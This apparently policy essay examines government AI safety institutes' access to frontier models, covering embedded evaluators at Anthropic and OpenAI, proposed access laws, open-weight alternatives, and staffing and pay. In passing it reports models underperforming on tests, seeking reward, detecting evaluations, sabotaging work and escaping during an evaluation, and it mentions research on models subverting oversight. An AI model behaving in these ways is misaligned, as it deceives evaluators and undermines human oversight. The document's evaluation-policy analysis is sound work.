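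Automation can still help with some of this research. A computer can check whether the theorem about debate follows from its definition of stability, and AI systems can look for simpler proofs or counterexamples. But the computer can't determine whether real arguments about AI safety are stable in that sense. Someone has to test this on people and models, and then judge whether the results will hold for stronger systems.

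Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that a government could fund now, without waiting for a superintelligent system. In one, a team uses AI to hide errors in a set of research papers, and reviewers with AI assistance try to find them. In another, agents continue research projects from the original notes and code, and researchers compare the agents' work with what people did. Other tests would measure whether agents can combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. The results would help officials decide how far to trust safety research written by AI, a decision they may face well before superintelligence arrives.

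Irving would also like governments to slow AI development. He thinks it should already have slowed down, and that even a pause of a few months just before a dangerous training run could help. Developers could use the pause to apply alignment methods that are two to ten times slower than their usual ones. They would be reluctant to use such slow methods while racing competitors. But a few months would probably be too short to invent those methods, so researchers would need to develop and test them beforehand.

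## Whether state researchers have the model access and staff they need

A state laboratory can run debates with volunteers and check proofs on its own, but it can find out whether OpenAI's next model hides its mistakes only if OpenAI gives it access. The value of government-funded research therefore depends partly on what companies show state researchers, and partly on whether the government can hire people who know what to look for.

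### What each kind of access allows

Testers have black-box access if they can only put questions to a model and read its answers. With white-box access they can also examine its weights, follow its internal activity and train it further. Grey-box access is a partial view, for example of the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have written. For research on loss of control, it helps to divide access more finely:

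| What the researcher can do | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Query the model as customers will use it | Can an agent keep a server running for a day without help? |
| Query a version without safeguards | Does the model lack a dangerous ability, or does it only refuse to use it? |
| Fine-tune the model (train it a little further) | Is the model scoring below its real ability? |
| Inspect the weights and internal activity | Does something inside the model change when it states a falsehood? |
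| Watch training and test intermediate versions | At what stage did the model start trying to please its grader? |

Suppose a model completes 10% of the tasks in a test of autonomy, and 60% after fine-tuning on a few dozen worked examples. The model probably had most of the ability already, since so few examples are unlikely to teach a skill from scratch. A tester who could only query the model would have reported that it was far from dangerous.

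Some questions require access to versions of a model from different points in training. Apollo Research and OpenAI traced reward-seeking through a training run of o3, and they couldn't have learned when the tendency grew from the finished model alone. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which limits what researchers can learn from any number of queries.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as parts of access too. The information testers get can range from almost nothing to the company's own test results and details of the training data, and their time before a release can range from none to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

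A week is a short time to look for rare behaviour. If an agent sabotages its work once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each attempt takes eight hours and the company lets the tester run 100 at a time, the test takes ten days, not counting time to fix a faulty test or investigate the result. A longer deadline and a higher usage limit help much more with this problem than deeper access does.

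The EU's code of practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that querying the model might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors might justify full access to its internals.

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving outside testers deeper access to their models. Testers who can see word probabilities can infer something about a model's size and design, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights. This would also keep a state laboratory from becoming another place where the weights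 could be stolen.

Researchers need some evidence that access to the model alone doesn't provide. To judge whether a company could stop a misbehaving agent, they need to know which agents its monitors cover, how quickly staff respond to alerts and what happened the last time an agent misbehaved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups source code, logs, training data and internal documents under "outside-the-box" access. It describes this access, and access to model internals, as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

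Investigators looking into an accident are in a similar position. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside regulator typically starts with only the system's inputs, outputs and anything else an outsider could observe, and needs the company's cooperation to get more access.

Much useful research, including debate theory, studies of human judges and safety-case sketches, needs no access to frontier models. AISI can also compare two monitoring schemes on a model that anyone can download, as long as the question is which scheme is better and not whether a particular company is safe.

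### What AISI and CAISI can see

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it relies on the companies' goodwill, and only legislation could change that. Companies have cooperated a good deal so far. AISI's tests of models before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and it also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI and CAISI's predecessor together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists both institutes among its outside testers and says that assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the candidates for launch.

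It is much less clear whether either institute can study models that companies don't plan to release. The AI Security Institute promises recruits "priority access to top models", which could mean early access to upcoming products or access to models that will never be released.

AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

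The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph report, said that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI had less than half that time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a hold of that length could last through an entire round of testing.

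The stated reason had some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and officials may want to fix those flaws before anyone abroad gets access to it. But the same reason will apply to every stronger model, so Britain can't assume that the September request was a one-off.

CAISI has the opposite advantage. It has little formal power, since companies take part voluntarily, but it is part of a government that they find hard to refuse. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it can do that, it can presumably also get its own testers access to those models.

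Informal pressure on companies is a poor basis for research, though, because an administration can stop applying it without any formal decision. A scientist planning a two-year study of how deception develops in training needs to know that access will last until the study ends. The public also can't check what CAISI has seen.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most thorough outside access in 2026 has gone to private organisations. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR, a nonprofit with no official powers, assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR study its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Neither government institute is publicly known to have such access.

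Tests of this kind became more urgent after the break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught that incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It stood to gain from this argument, because it was then preparing to offer such evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute, since the agents escaped during an evaluation.

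Anthropic went furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models.

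Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive internal data to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The public may never see some of this material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outside check should reveal this kind of disagreement, and nobody could have found it by querying a product.

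The companion report lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe which ones mattered. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

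OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

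The terms differ enough to set side by side:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people on site | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks from early December |
| What it can study | Roughly what an employee could | Selected models and training versions, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
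| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public material |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their own oversight or that of their successors. Apollo will look for such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's everyday internal use, and will check whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. This is loss-of-control research, and most of it would be impossible from outside OpenAI.

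METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what goes on inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

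Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. This restriction matters most for loss of control, because the danger may appear first in those models. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to government ministers. Transluce can ask for more access during the project and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, which puts slight pressure on OpenAI to agree.

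The two companies have named no government body as an evaluator. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. The absence of government evaluators looks like a missed opportunity for both sides. Government scientists have no rival model to improve, so a company has less reason to fear that what they learn will speed up a competitor. These scientists could also brief ministers on evidence that METR had to leave out of its public report. But an American company may not want British officials in its offices, and after September it may not feel free to invite them.

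### Making access compulsory

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that governments stop relying on companies to invite them to test models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems' role in building their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Governments could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give testers far longer than the few days they often get now.

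Amodei's plan is a company executive's outline, not a bill. The closest thing to an industry-wide rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would burden it little and its rivals more. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but Anthropic's use of evaluators is also evidence that a frontier company can comply and stay in business.

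The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a stricter proposal introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before release and provide code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The House bill that would establish CAISI in law is milder and has advanced further, with unanimous approval in committee. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

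California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The officials learn what each company concluded but don't get to examine the models themselves.

Britain promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek a way to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, AISI still can't compel anyone to cooperate. Burnham proposed four guardrails in November, including independent checks, but as terms for an agreement among governments.

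The EU has gone further than either. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. This power covers only models that companies put on the European market, so it would not apply if a company kept its strongest model in California and never sold it.

A British law would have the same weakness. Parliament could make access a condition of selling AI in Britain, and companies would probably accept that for their products. The law would have much less power over an internal model in another country, especially if the White House had asked the company not to share it. Only American law can reliably compel American companies to give access to their internal models. To study those models, Britain needs an agreement with the US government more than it needs a law of its own.

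### What open-weight models can replace

Researchers who can't get into a company can still do useful work by downloading a model. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, three of which had no company involvement. All three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR worked with the developer on the other 12.

AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of what a state laboratory could do with open models. If a company uses its best model internally for, say, three months before releasing it, open models would be seven to ten months behind what the company is running. This gap hardly matters for a two-year study, like many of those in the Alignment Project, because the closed model that looked indispensable when the grant began will be out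 of date before the results appear.

The lag matters a great deal to an official who must decide this month whether a model is dangerous, because the company may be two releases ahead by the time an open model matches it. The cyber figure also may not apply to deception or long-term planning.

Findings from an open model may not apply to a closed one, even if the two are equally capable. Two systems with equal scores on a cyber test can have had quite different training, and one may cheat much more than the other. Researchers can use open weights to learn whether a method for detecting deception works at all, or how a monitor performs against an agent stronger than itself, but not whether a closed model such as Claude is deceptive. Downloaded weights also don't normally come with the intermediate versions and training records needed to study how a trait develops.

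Open weights supply four of the five kinds of access in the first table: unlimited queries, versions without safeguards, fine-tuning and inspection. No company can take the weights back. This access is enough for most control experiments, most work on reading a model's internal activity, and model organisms, which researchers have to train themselves anyway. By my rough division, there are only two things researchers could not study with open weights: how frontier training shapes a model, and whether a particular company has its own systems under control.

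### Staff, pay and computers

Access to models is of little use to researchers who can't interpret what they see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made this point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic, EconoTimes reported. She said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If it divided them evenly among its six risk areas, each would have about 17, which is a serious research group but not a large one. Putting six people in each of the four companies METR assessed in the spring would take 24, about a quarter of the technical staff.

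CAISI could hardly attempt it. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, its whole $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing, and the same four teams would take more than half of them. The centre has also struggled to keep its leaders. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April that Chris Fall would be its new director, but by November it had no permanent head.

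Pay is a difficulty for both. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. About half of the top figure was a "technical talent allowance" added to the ordinary civil service salary, which lets the institute pay a specialist far more than an official of the same grade. Research jobs at Anthropic typically started near $300,000 at the time, or about £225,000, before any shares. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000.

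Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays. They point to an account by the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule that departments choose officials on merit through open competition, and can allow exceptions when a post is urgent or highly specialised. Speed matters because a researcher with an offer from a company won't wait through months of ordinary government recruitment.

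People also join for reasons other than money. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving said he had never worked anywhere where people so uniformly took AI seriously. He also described unusually direct access to senior decision makers, and thought there were few better places for someone early in their career who wanted both technical work and public purpose. He was advertising his own job at the time, but a government can give a 28-year-old researcher the chance to brief a minister, which a company mostly can't do.

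Keeping experienced people is harder. AISI has lost its chief scientist and several alignment researchers. Companies, nonprofits such as METR and now ordinary consultancies are competing for the same few hundred specialists. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two firms say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. That is an average of at least $200 million a year for each firm, or 20 times CAISI's budget. Some of the money will go toward recruiting people governments also want to hire.

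A state laboratory with a modest share of a national supercomputer can experiment on very large open models. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. An open model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte if each weight takes one byte, so 11 of those chips can hold it. Fine-tuning takes several times as many. The laboratory still can't train a model on the scale of a company's flagship, which may use hundreds of thousands of newer chips.

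On its recruitment page, AISI says that it has "substantial funding and computing resources" and needs top talent. A recruitment page is unlikely to mention budget problems, so this isn't proof that money is plentiful. But Irving's account is consistent with it, since he asked for experienced research directors and not for a larger budget.

### Shortages that money can fix

Raising the pay of 100 researchers by £100,000 each would cost about £10 million a year, before pensions and taxes. That is around a sixth of AISI's estimated annual budget, less than a tenth of the extra £120 million the Treasury promised in October, and trivial compared with the sums in Jones's model. The raise would bring the institute's senior salaries up to roughly where company salaries began in 2025, but it wouldn't match shares in a company about to go public. Other civil servants would resent it, so ministers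 would have to defend an exception that already looks generous inside government.

More money would also pay for longer contracts, more computing for work on open models and enough staff to accept a company's invitation. For CAISI, more money is close to a precondition for everything else. Doubling its budget to the $20 million in the House bill would still leave the centre smaller than AISI and unable to do much research after paying for testing.

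Raising state researchers' pay would not give them the right to see companies' internal models. Companies can grant access by contract, and METR's experience suggests that some will, but they choose the evaluator, the subject and when the access ends. A law could set a minimum testing period, include internal models, and let government scientists see what is left out of the public version of a report. It would achieve little until the government had hired people able to use those rights.

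State researchers would still be at some disadvantage even with a generous budget and a good law on model access. An inspector can watch a training run, but only the company can change the reward halfway through and train the model again. Experiments at that scale are so expensive that a government would have to build its own frontier laboratory to run them, which would add another competitor to the AI race.

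Embedded evaluators have made this list of disadvantages shorter than it looked a year ago. Until 2026, most people would have assumed that outsiders couldn't get access to checkpoints, raw reasoning and internal incident records, but six people from a nonprofit now have much of that access at Anthropic. Outsiders had lacked it mostly because the company hadn't consented. Now that Anthropic has shown such access to be practical, a legislature can require it. Before any such law passes, AISI could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to let its staff work alongside METR's, on the condition that they may tell ministers everything they find.
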